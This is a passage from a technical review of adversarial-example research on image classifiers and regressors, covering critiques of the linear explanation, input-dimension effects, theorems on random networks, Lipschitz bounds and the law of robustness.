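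Goodfellow and colleagues' broadest claim is that "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." The failed attempts to train deep quadratic networks support this claim. The adversarially trained maxout network complicates it, since it used the same piecewise linear units as the original but resisted the one-step attack much better. Goodfellow and colleagues expected that better optimisation methods might eventually overcome the trade-off between ease of training and stability by making it possible to train more nonlinear models successfully.

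## Objections to the linear explanation and later tests of it

Critics have disputed all three premises of the linear explanation: that the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of input coordinates, that deep networks are close to linear around their inputs, and that these two properties are enough to make a classifier easy to fool.

### The clean score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the formula εmn covers only the change in the score under attack. The unperturbed score w·x also grows with n if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio of the change to the unperturbed score stays constant.

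To illustrate this, they trained one linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the usual 28 × 28 images, and another to do so in versions enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation. They added a little random noise to every pixel in both sets. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make each misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations of ℓ2 norm 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a typical change per pixel of 0.16 and 0.155. The attack was therefore about as visible in the large images as in the small ones, even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

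They also constructed two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. To reach its boundary, an attacker must turn the right half mid-grey, and a person would also place such an image between the two classes. In the ℓ∞ norm the robust radius is 0.5, half the full range of brightness, even though the classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

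Tanay and Griffin admit that this problem is very artificial, but it still refutes the literal claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also make the more cautious claim that a linear model "can have adversarial examples if its input has sufficient dimensionality". The black and white images don't contradict this claim, but it doesn't predict on which datasets a linear model will have adversarial examples.

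Tanay and Griffin object to the evidence from logistic regression. They see the average 3 minus the average 7 in the perturbation for 3s and 7s, where Goodfellow and colleagues saw no recognisable pattern. The perturbation is also plainly visible on the altered digits, unlike the fine-grained static that made a network classify the panda as a gibbon. They conclude that we can learn little about the weakness of deep networks on photographs from that of linear classifiers on MNIST. Their own explanation is that a classifier's boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data without the classifier losing accuracy.

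But how visible the attack is depends partly on the classifier. Tanay and Griffin note that their support vector machine would have made fewer errors with less regularisation. In the 2013 experiments, less than half as much change per pixel fooled the weakly regularised linear model.

### Weights that shrink as inputs multiply

The formula εmn also treats the average weight m as fixed while n grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that m normally shrinks as n grows. Engineers normally start training from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, to keep signals from growing or fading from layer to layer. With n inputs, a typical weight then has size 1/√n, and the effect of an ℓ∞ attack grows like n/√n = √n.

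The objection about ratios also does not hold under this scaling, at least before training. The scaling keeps the clean score at roughly the same size whatever the number of inputs, d, so the ratio of the attack's effect to the clean score also grows like √d. For example, if a single linear unit has Gaussian weights of variance 1/d and inputs of size about 1, its clean score has a standard deviation of 1, and an attack with ε = 0.007 can change that score by about 0.8 × 0.007 × √d.

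| Inputs d | Change under attack | Share of labels the attack can flip |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.16 | 12% |
| 150,528 | 2.17 | 97% |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √d growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, including fully connected and convolutional ones. Adding layers creates more paths from a pixel to the output, but the smaller weights on those paths exactly compensate, so the gradient's typical size doesn't depend on the architecture. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, because their shortcut connections break one of its assumptions.

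Training changes the weights, so they tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, and trained convolutional networks of very similar structure, with equal numbers of parameters, on each size. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves the input back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and the share of images whose label the attack could change rose with it.

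Both groups enlarged small images, but only one found the larger images more vulnerable. The results probably differ because of how the models divided a pixel's weight among its copies. Suppose a pixel should have a weight of 1 and enlarging the image turns it into four copies. Weights of 0.25 on each copy give the same clean score as weights of 2, −1, 1 and −1, since both sets add up to 1. But an ℓ∞ attacker can change each copy independently, so the attacker's effect on the score depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second.

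A support vector machine penalises large weights, which favours an even split of weight across identical copies of a pixel. A neural network starts from random weights of mixed sign. In a fully connected first layer, the weights on identical copies receive identical updates during training, so the initial differences between them persist unless something else removes them. These differences have no effect on any clean image, but an attacker can fully exploit them.

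Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' other results fit this account. During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, which suggested to them that networks revert to something like their initial behaviour away from the training data. Training on PGD attacks weakened and eventually removed the dependence on dimension, as if the network first shrank each image back to its original size. Accuracy began to fall at about the training strength at which the dependence disappeared.

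Extra pixels can also carry real information. In a second experiment, on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, networks trained on PGD attacks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the original 256 × 256 images than on shrunken copies.

### The 2026 resolution experiments

Enlarging an image by copying pixels is an odd way to add dimensions. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution images to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels per side. They used three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds (15 classes), photographs of food (30 classes), and synthetic pictures that the network had to attribute to one of ten image generators. They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures and four training or defence methods at each resolution on each dataset. For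 each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that was enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

The measure allows a direct test of the competing predictions. Enlarging an image from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies the number of coordinates by 39. If only the ratio of perturbation to image mattered, as Tanay and Griffin argued, the required change per pixel would stay the same. If the required ℓ2 norm stayed the same, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. The table gives the mean squared change in millionths.

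| Dataset and network | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Factor of decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, ResNet-50, ordinary training | 13.5 | 1.72 | 7.8 |
| Food, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 316 | 56.8 | 5.6 |
| Generators, EfficientNet, ordinary training | 6.36 | 0.758 | 8.4 |
| Generators, EfficientNet, adversarial training | 34.6 | 1.49 | 23 |
| Generators, ResNet-50, ordinary training | 6.93 | 0.0526 | 132 |

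For the most robust network at each resolution, the decrease ranged from about 6-fold on food to more than 20-fold on the generators. Larger images were therefore consistently easier to attack. The difference was usually smaller than a constant ℓ2 norm would imply, but occasionally much larger.

Shrinking a photograph removes fine detail as well as coordinates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the number of coordinates as the cause. A network trained on larger photographs can learn to rely on that detail, which a faint perturbation easily disturbs. The effect was strongest on the generator task, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect the networks depend on weak cues.

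Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found evidence against one rival explanation, which derives the effect of dimension from the data. Some theorems show that if each class is spread smoothly through the space of possible images, nearly every image must lie close to another class's region, for any classifier. The researchers estimated the volume of a box containing all the images of a class, after generating enough altered copies to make the estimate possible. If the volume is e^(−λn), a larger λ means a more tightly confined class. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 to 2.91 at 96 × 96. Real classes therefore occupy a vanishingly small share of the space, and with these values the theorem they checked gives no such guarantee. They leave open whether the remaining cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

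### Counting linear pieces

A ReLU network is linear within each of its pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, by Sotoudeh and Thakur, gives an algorithm for calculating exactly how many of these pieces lie on the straight line between an image and its adversarial version. The algorithm follows the line through the network layer by layer and records every point where a unit switches on or off. Between consecutive points, the network is linear along the line.

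They drew lines from test images to versions that the fast gradient sign method had altered successfully, and compared them with lines of the same length in random directions. If the network were exactly linear over that distance, each line would lie within one piece, but the lines towards adversarial examples crossed many. In one set of results for ordinarily trained networks, these lines crossed more pieces per unit of distance than the random lines did, by a median factor of 1.36. The middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76, so the excess was modest, and for about a quarter of the images there was none. If attacks exploited unusually linear directions, one would expect their lines to cross fewer pieces than the random lines.

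This rules out exact linearity, which the attack doesn't need. Write ∇f(x) for the gradient of the score at x. For any step u,

f(x + u) = f(x) + u·∇f(x) + error

where the error is at most ‖u‖₂ times the largest change in the gradient within a distance ‖u‖₂ of x. Suppose that the gradient changes by no more than a third of its own length over the distance in question. A step straight against it then lowers the score at no less than two thirds of the predicted rate, so the boundary is at most 1.5 times as far away as the linear formula says. The line may cross hundreds of pieces on the way. Each crossing switches a single unit, and in a wide network one unit contributes little to the gradient.

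Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and tested the weaker condition too. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in all the pieces along the line, weighting each piece by its length. The average error was more than 250%, so the gradient in their networks was far from constant, which is the strongest evidence against the premise of linearity.

A large measured error does not quite show that the linear prediction fails, because the score along a line depends only on the component of the gradient in that direction. If the other components change a lot, the error is large, but the score can still fall steadily. The average error over images can also be large even if the gradient changed little for many of them.

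Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how well gradients predict successful attacks. They trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different methods and strengths of protection, then attacked them with PGD, using perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of the loss gradient almost perfectly predicted the share of labels that the attack could change, whichever training method was used. Penalising the gradient at the training images, which takes no account of how it changes nearby, protected the networks about as well as training on many-step attacks. For perturbations this small, most of the vulnerability therefore seems to come from the linear part of the loss. However, most of these networks had some protection, and the linear approximation gets worse as perturbations grow.

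Robust networks were more linear than ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted as few as a fifth as many linear pieces over the same distance in networks trained with PGD or with DiffAI, a method for training provably robust networks. Robust training should have reduced near-linearity if that were itself the weakness. But a linear score makes a network vulnerable only if it is steep compared with the margin.

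### A boundary in a random direction

The black and white images show that a linear classifier with many inputs can be robust. Most linear classifiers are not, if "most" means that the direction of w is chosen at random. Let f(x) = w·x. The distance from x to the boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ |cos φ|

where φ is the angle between w and x. In d dimensions two random directions are almost perpendicular, and the cosine between them is typically about 1/√d in size. The boundary therefore lies at a distance of about ‖x‖₂/√d.

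A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. A change of 1.8% of the input's length is typically enough to reach the boundary. For a photograph with 150,528 coordinates, 0.26% is typically enough.

The classifier in Tanay and Griffin's example is robust because its weights point along the difference between the classes. Its boundary passes through the uniformly mid-grey image, and an image's distance from the boundary is about 87% of its distance from mid-grey. For a random boundary through the same point, with 10,000 pixels, the figure would typically be 1%. Learning algorithms don't choose directions at random, and where a trained classifier falls between these extremes depends on the data and the training.

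### Theorems about random networks

Since 2020, several theorems have extended this calculation from random linear functions to deep networks with random weights. The table lists three, each for fixed depth and growing input dimension d.

| Theorem | Network | Condition on width | Perturbation that flips the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Each layer vanishingly narrow compared with the one before | ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors |
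| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | A constant times ‖x‖/√d |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth units | Layers do not widen too much | A constant times ‖x‖/√d for typical inputs |

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that most ReLU networks with random weights and shrinking layers can be fooled by small changes to the input. They follow the gradient continuously from x, adjusting the direction as the gradient changes. If the input has length √d, the score at x is almost certainly no larger than about √(log d). The gradient also keeps at least a fixed minimum length throughout a ball around x, because a random matrix that reduces the dimension still reaches every output direction even when many of its input units are off. The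 score therefore starts small and falls at a guaranteed rate, so it soon changes sign. Because the path can turn with the gradient, this proof needs even less linearity than a single-step attack does.

Their assumption that layers shrink excludes most networks in use. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri, Gidel and Tachet des Combes dropped it in 2021 for networks with one hidden layer. In the same year, *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, extended the result to any fixed depth and a wide range of widths, and showed that one step along the gradient is enough to produce an adversarial example. They bound the change in the gradient near the input x, layer by layer, and find that it is a vanishing fraction of the gradient's length. Random ReLU networks are vulnerable because they behave locally like random linear functions, which is close to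 what Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed.

Bartlett and colleagues proved the guarantee only for enormous networks. Their proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is a constant. With one hidden layer, C = 1 and d_max = 3,072, this minimum has more than 200 digits. Such conditions usually reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour of networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) report in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that Montanari and Wu removed all restrictions on width in 2023.

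Fixed depth matters because Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random network computes a nearly constant function if its depth grows as a large enough power of d. Such a function has no adversarial examples, but it is useless as a classifier.

Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In 2025, Daniely showed that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too, but at a greater distance than ‖x‖/√d and without a way to find them. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved that adversarial examples also exist at the shorter distance and that one gradient step can find them. With probability at least 0.95, a step of bounded length flips the sign of the score. Their theorem requires smooth units, so it covers smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself.

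The last step of their argument shows how a nearly constant gradient leads to an attack. Suppose that the score at x is at most a, that the gradient there has length at least C, and that it changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient then has length at least 2C/3 everywhere within that distance. Moving against the gradient for a distance of 2a/C lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The hard part of the proof is showing that random convolutional networks meet these three conditions.

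None of these theorems applies to a trained network. A random network's labels are unrelated to what an image shows, so changing one is not really an error, and training moves the weights away from their random values. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to be vulnerable for the same reason.

Daniely and Schacham offer limited evidence that trained networks may have adversarial examples for the same reason as random networks. They trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell odd digits from even ones, after scaling every MNIST image to length 28 so that ‖x‖/√d equals 1. For most of the 1,000 digits tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. This is further than the typical distance for a random boundary but still a small fraction of the image's length. The result doesn't settle the question, because MNIST is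 a single easy dataset and the distances could be similar for different reasons.

### Which premises stand

The premise that an attack's effect grows with the input dimension d holds in a weaker form. In a network with freshly initialised weights, the effect of an ℓ∞ attack grows like √d rather than d. In most experiments with trained networks, larger images have been easier to attack. But suitable weights or adversarial training can prevent the effect from growing with dimension.

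The premise about linearity is false if it means that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. Random networks have a nearly constant gradient over the distance between the two if they are wide enough and not too deep. The evidence for trained networks conflicts, because gradients predict small attacks well, but Sotoudeh and Thakur measured large changes in the gradient between an image and its adversarial version.

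Linearity and high dimension alone do not guarantee adversarial examples, but they do when the weights are poorly aligned with the differences between the classes, as random weights almost always are. Goodfellow and colleagues explained how a classifier with such weights amplifies a small perturbation, but not why training on real images would produce a network whose score changes steeply with the input and whose margin is small.

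## What smoothness means for a network and what it costs

Szegedy and colleagues called trained networks "fairly discontinuous", while Goodfellow and colleagues called them too linear. Both can be true of the same network, because "smooth" can refer to at least three properties of a function.

- A function has a small Lipschitz constant if it changes slowly everywhere. The constant is the smallest L for which |f(x + r) − f(x)| ≤ L‖r‖ holds for every input x and every perturbation r.
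- A function has a small slope near the data if it changes slowly around the inputs the model is likely to receive, even if it is steep elsewhere.
- A function has small curvature if its gradient stays nearly the same as the input moves, however large that gradient is.

A small Lipschitz constant guarantees a small slope near the data but not small curvature. Neither a small slope near the data nor small curvature guarantees either of the other two properties. In the table, x is a single number and the data lie at x = −1 and x = 1.

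| Function | Lipschitz constant | Largest slope near the data | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.001 sin(1000x) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| tanh(100x) | 100 | almost 0 | about 7,700 |

The function 100x has no curvature, but it is steep enough that changing x by 0.01 changes its output by 1. Szegedy and colleagues were describing steepness, because a continuous function that rises steeply looks much like one that jumps. Goodfellow and colleagues were describing low curvature, but in their account a linear score can also be steep, since the effects of many small weights add up.

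The two groups disagreed about the remedy. Szegedy and colleagues proposed limiting the slope everywhere, which would rule out tanh(100x). Goodfellow and colleagues wanted networks to learn functions of that kind, which are flat near the training examples. As a regressor, 100x responds far more than tanh(100x) to small changes near the data, but the two are equally robust as classifiers because both change sign at x = 0.

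### Bounding the Lipschitz constant layer by layer

Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a whole network by bounding each layer separately. A ReLU layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds constants b, and replaces negative results with zero. The last step never moves two numbers further apart, and the constants cancel when one output is subtracted from another. If φ is the function that the layer computes, then

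‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖r‖

Here ‖W‖ is the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. A perturbation of length ‖r‖ therefore has length at most ‖W₁‖‖r‖ after the first layer and at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖‖r‖ after the second. For a network of K layers,

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, never increases the distance between two inputs, so it doesn't make the product larger. Szegedy and colleagues calculated these bounds for AlexNet, using Fourier transforms for the convolutional layers.

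| AlexNet layer | Bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

The product leaves out AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, which have bounds of their own. Without them, it would allow a perturbation of length 0.001 to change the output by up to 793. Such a perturbation may not exist, because the product is the true Lipschitz constant only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

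Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has an operator norm of 10, so the product of their norms is 100. Together they return every positive input unchanged, and their true Lipschitz constant is 1.

A small product, by contrast, guarantees a limit on how much any attack can change the output. If the product is 2, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2. Szegedy and colleagues therefore suggested penalising the bounds during training. For a classifier, though, the bound must be small compared with the margin to rule out a change of label. Dividing the weights and constants of AlexNet's last layer by a million would bring the product below 1, but it would shrink the margins by the same factor and leave every label unchanged.

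### Estimating slopes

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear piece, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest gradient on any piece. Finding it is hard because there can be so many pieces. Each unit is either on or off, so 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰, and AlexNet has 8,192 units in its first two fully connected layers alone. Many of the possible patterns never occur, but working out which ones do is a large search.

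Researchers estimate the Lipschitz constant from below and from above. The gradient norm at any input gives a lower bound, as does the ratio |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ for any pair of inputs. A successful attack on a regressor supplies such a pair. The product of the layers' constants gives an upper bound. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) mentions optimisation methods that give tighter upper bounds. It also mentions CLEVER, which uses extreme value statistics to estimate the slope near one input. An estimate from sampled gradients may miss a steep spot that an attacker finds, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound.

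### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, if the training data are noisy, a network needs far more parameters to fit them and keep its Lipschitz constant small than it needs just to fit them.

Their theorem concerns n training examples with d input coordinates each and labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. No function of the input can have an expected squared error below σ², so a model whose training error is lower has fitted some of the noise. Write τ for how far below σ² its training error lies. With high probability, every function f in a family with p parameters that achieves such a fit satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

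Lip(f) ≥ (τ/σ) √(nd/p)

In the standard examples the inputs have length about 1, so with a Lipschitz constant near 1, the output changes substantially only over distances comparable to those between typical inputs. As a rule of thumb, fitting n numbers takes about n parameters. With p = n, the square root is √d, which is 28 for an MNIST image. Reducing it to 1 takes nd parameters, which for MNIST is 784 times as many.

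The theorem rests on three main assumptions.

- The labels are noisy, so σ² is greater than zero. Without noise, the true function might itself be smooth and belong to the family, and a small model could then fit the data perfectly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L is close to its average on almost all inputs: the probability of a deviation of t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property.
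- Small changes in the parameters make only small changes in the function, and the parameters are not astronomically large.

Without a limit on the size of the parameters, counting them would be meaningless. A single parameter could specify a function from a numbered list containing an approximation to every Lipschitz function. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that uses enormous weights to do something similar.

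### Why smooth functions fit noise badly

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, 1 or −1, and f has to fit them exactly. If f is chosen before seeing the data, its average over all inputs is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, f equals that label on a share of inputs no larger than 2exp(−d/(2cL²)), which is about three in ten million when d = 784, L = 5 and c = 1. Roughly half the training examples carry that label, and f fits the data only if all of them fall in this set. Ignoring constants in the exponent, the probability of this is at most exp(−nd/L²).

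A family of functions gives the model many chances to succeed. The probability that at least one of N functions fits is no more than N times the bound for a single function:

N exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

This is negligible unless L is at least about √(nd/log N). A network's weights can take infinitely many values, but rounding the weights changes the function very little. If each of p weights takes one of 1,000 values, there are 1000^p functions and log N is about 6.9p. Replacing log N with p gives the law.

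Bubeck and Sellke show that if an imperfect fit has a training error of σ² − τ, its outputs must correlate with the noise in the labels. A smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs, so its outputs are unlikely to correlate with that noise by chance.

The same counting applies to a compressed network. If only s of its p weights are non-zero, s replaces p, apart from a logarithmic factor. The law therefore still applies to a small network distilled from a large one, unless the large network is exponentially large.

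### A function that nearly attains the bound

Bubeck and Sellke show with a simple construction that roughly nd parameters are enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, as long as their number is no more than polynomial in d. Place a bump at each training input xᵢ, with height equal to its label yᵢ:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ g(‖x − xᵢ‖)

For instance, g can equal 1 at distance 0 and fall linearly to 0 at distance 1/2. The bumps then never overlap, f fits every label exactly, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) parameters.

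With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. This shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps must be narrower by the same factor and correspondingly steeper. The resulting Lipschitz constant is of order √(nd/p), which matches the law up to logarithmic factors for any p between roughly n and nd.

This function would be useless for prediction. A new random point on the sphere is about 1.4 away from every training point, so f gives it the value 0. The construction shows only that nd parameters are enough to memorise labels smoothly.

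### The estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real data in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In 2018, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues measured how the robust accuracy of networks trained on MNIST depends on their size. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke guess that the 60,000 training images behave as if they had between 15 and 150 dimensions, not 784, so nd would be 1 to 10 million. This is closer to the experimental results than one parameter per image, which would be 60,000.

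"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" applies its law to ImageNet, which has 14 million images with about 200,000 coordinates each, and assumes that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates. By this estimate, a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. The paper raises the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because networks were too small.

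The ImageNet result depends largely on the choice of dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for the dimension of ImageNet, which would give 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached. They prefer a larger value because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. They also note that the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images in the ℓ∞ norm, whereas the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, and that the noise level of MNIST is unclear.

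The comparison also treats the constant in the law as close to 1. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a proof with explicit constants, where the bound has a factor of 1/512. For 60,000 examples, 784 dimensions and 60,000 parameters, the resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is less than 0.06, which is too small to rule out anything of interest. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, but as things stand the law shows how the bound scales, not how many parameters a given dataset needs.

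### What the bound leaves open

The law bounds the function's steepest slope, but an attacker starts from a particular input, where the slope may be smaller. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while the average of its squared gradient is exponentially small. The bump function is an example, because it is steep near the training points and flat almost everywhere else. A function can therefore have a large Lipschitz constant and still have a small slope at most new inputs.

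Label noise is a realistic assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in widely used datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. But the law applies only to models that fit the noise, so one way to avoid the law is to stop training before a model fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke cite 2020 experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter as confirmation that early stopping helps.

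Having enough parameters does not by itself make a model smooth. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, which train only the last layer of a random network. By the sensitivity measure they used, these models stayed non-robust no matter how many parameters they had. Another simplified type of network became robust once p reached about nd.

Bubeck and Sellke state the law for squared error and say that regression is much better suited to Lipschitz constants than classification is. They extend the argument to other bounded losses, provided the loss doesn't change too quickly with the model's output. Peter reports that Das, Batra and Srivastava proved a version in 2025 for Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes several common in classification. These results still concern the steepness of the score, and a classifier can rescale its score freely.

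von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Their theorem covers finite families of classifiers, such as networks with rounded weights, and takes p to be the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Suppose that a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error that any member of the family can achieve. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the shape of the classes, its average distance to the boundary is then at most of order √(p/(nd)), for p between n and nd. With p close to n, this is 1/√d, the typical distance to a boundary in a random direction for inputs of length 1. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances.

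### Other data and other networks

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved two lower bounds for any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1. The first, of order τ√(n/p), lacks the factor √d, and they infer that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. But this weaker lower bound doesn't show that about n parameters are enough for any particular distribution, and the stronger bound still holds for isoperimetric data.

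Wu and colleagues' second bound, of order τn^(1/d), holds for any number of parameters. As n grows, the training points get closer together, and a function that fits noisy labels must change sharply between close neighbours. They conclude that big data hurts robustness in this setting. The effect is tiny unless d is small. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.01 when d = 784 and 3.0 when d = 10, and the theorem's constants reduce these values by a factor of more than 700.

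Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured in 2021 that the law holds for networks with one hidden layer, with no limit on the weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise linear units, with inputs drawn from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution. For m hidden units, the bound is of order √(n/m), which agrees with √(nd/p) because such a network has about md parameters. Wu and colleagues state the conjecture with p in place of m, which makes it weaker by a factor of about √d.

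Shmalo's proof relates slope to curvature. All the curvature of a ReLU network lies in its kinks, where a unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, its slope never exceeds L, so the gradient can jump by at most 2L. In a network with one hidden layer, kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so a small L keeps every kink small. Huge weights then give the network no extra freedom, and the counting argument works again.

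Peter extends the law to inputs that are less tightly concentrated than isoperimetry requires, and to sequences in which each input depends on the one before. In both cases the bound still grows as √(nd/p), but only if the number of parameters, p, is below a limit. For the less concentrated inputs, that limit is at most about 61n, and a logarithmic factor lowers it further. In high dimensions this excludes the models with nd parameters that could fit the data smoothly. For dependent inputs, the limit is below n/2,700.

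### From training data to new data

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalisation, meaning low error on new inputs under attack. More, Das and colleagues prove one connection for squared error. Let E be the ordinary training error and ε the perturbation budget in the ℓ2 norm. An attack can change each output by at most Lε, so the training error under attack is at most

(√E + Lε)²

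On new data, the error is at least σ² even without an attack. For example, if σ² = 0.25, E = 0.09, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.16, while the error on new data is at least 0.25. A smooth model that has memorised noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower bounds on L. One is of order n^(1/d), like the bound of Wu and colleagues. Another applies to functions whose error under attack is small, and for a fixed positive ε it stops growing as n increases. The bound of Wu and colleagues still applies to those functions, so their L must still grow with n, and the second bound is just weaker when n is large. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, so they don't show whether larger networks generalise better under attack.

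## Small perturbations and large errors in regression

An attack on a regressor counts as successful only if it changes the output by more than a chosen threshold while the true quantity stays the same, or nearly so. A threshold is needed because a regressor has no label to flip, and the choice of threshold needs to be justified.

### What justifies a threshold

Rim, Baraldi and colleagues (2022), in *Tsunami Early Warning From Global Navigation Satellite System Data*, trained convolutional networks to forecast tsunamis. The input is less than nine minutes of satellite positioning data, which record how the ground moves during an earthquake. The output is the height of the sea at selected places over six hours. Rim, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *A Stability Analysis of Neural Networks*, later attacked such a network. They call f unstable at x if some perturbation r, no longer than ε‖x‖,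 satisfies

‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≥ C‖r‖ / ‖x‖

For tsunamis they set ε = 0.005 and C = 20. A 0.5% change in the measurements then counts if it changes the forecast by 10% or more. So does a 0.1% change that alters the forecast by 2%.

They give two reasons for these values. Real positioning data contain noise of about this size, so a working system will meet such perturbations without any attacker. And the height of a tsunami is a stable function of the earthquake and its seismic signal, so the real waves would hardly change. The first reason justifies the budget, and the second justifies blaming the network for the change in its forecast. Neither singles out 10%. In fact Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, describe the same tsunami case with a threshold of 0.3, and say that the threshold has to suit each dataset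 and task. (Their printed condition, ‖f(x + r)‖ ≥ 0.3‖f(x)‖ in this case, omits the subtraction. An unperturbed input would satisfy it.)

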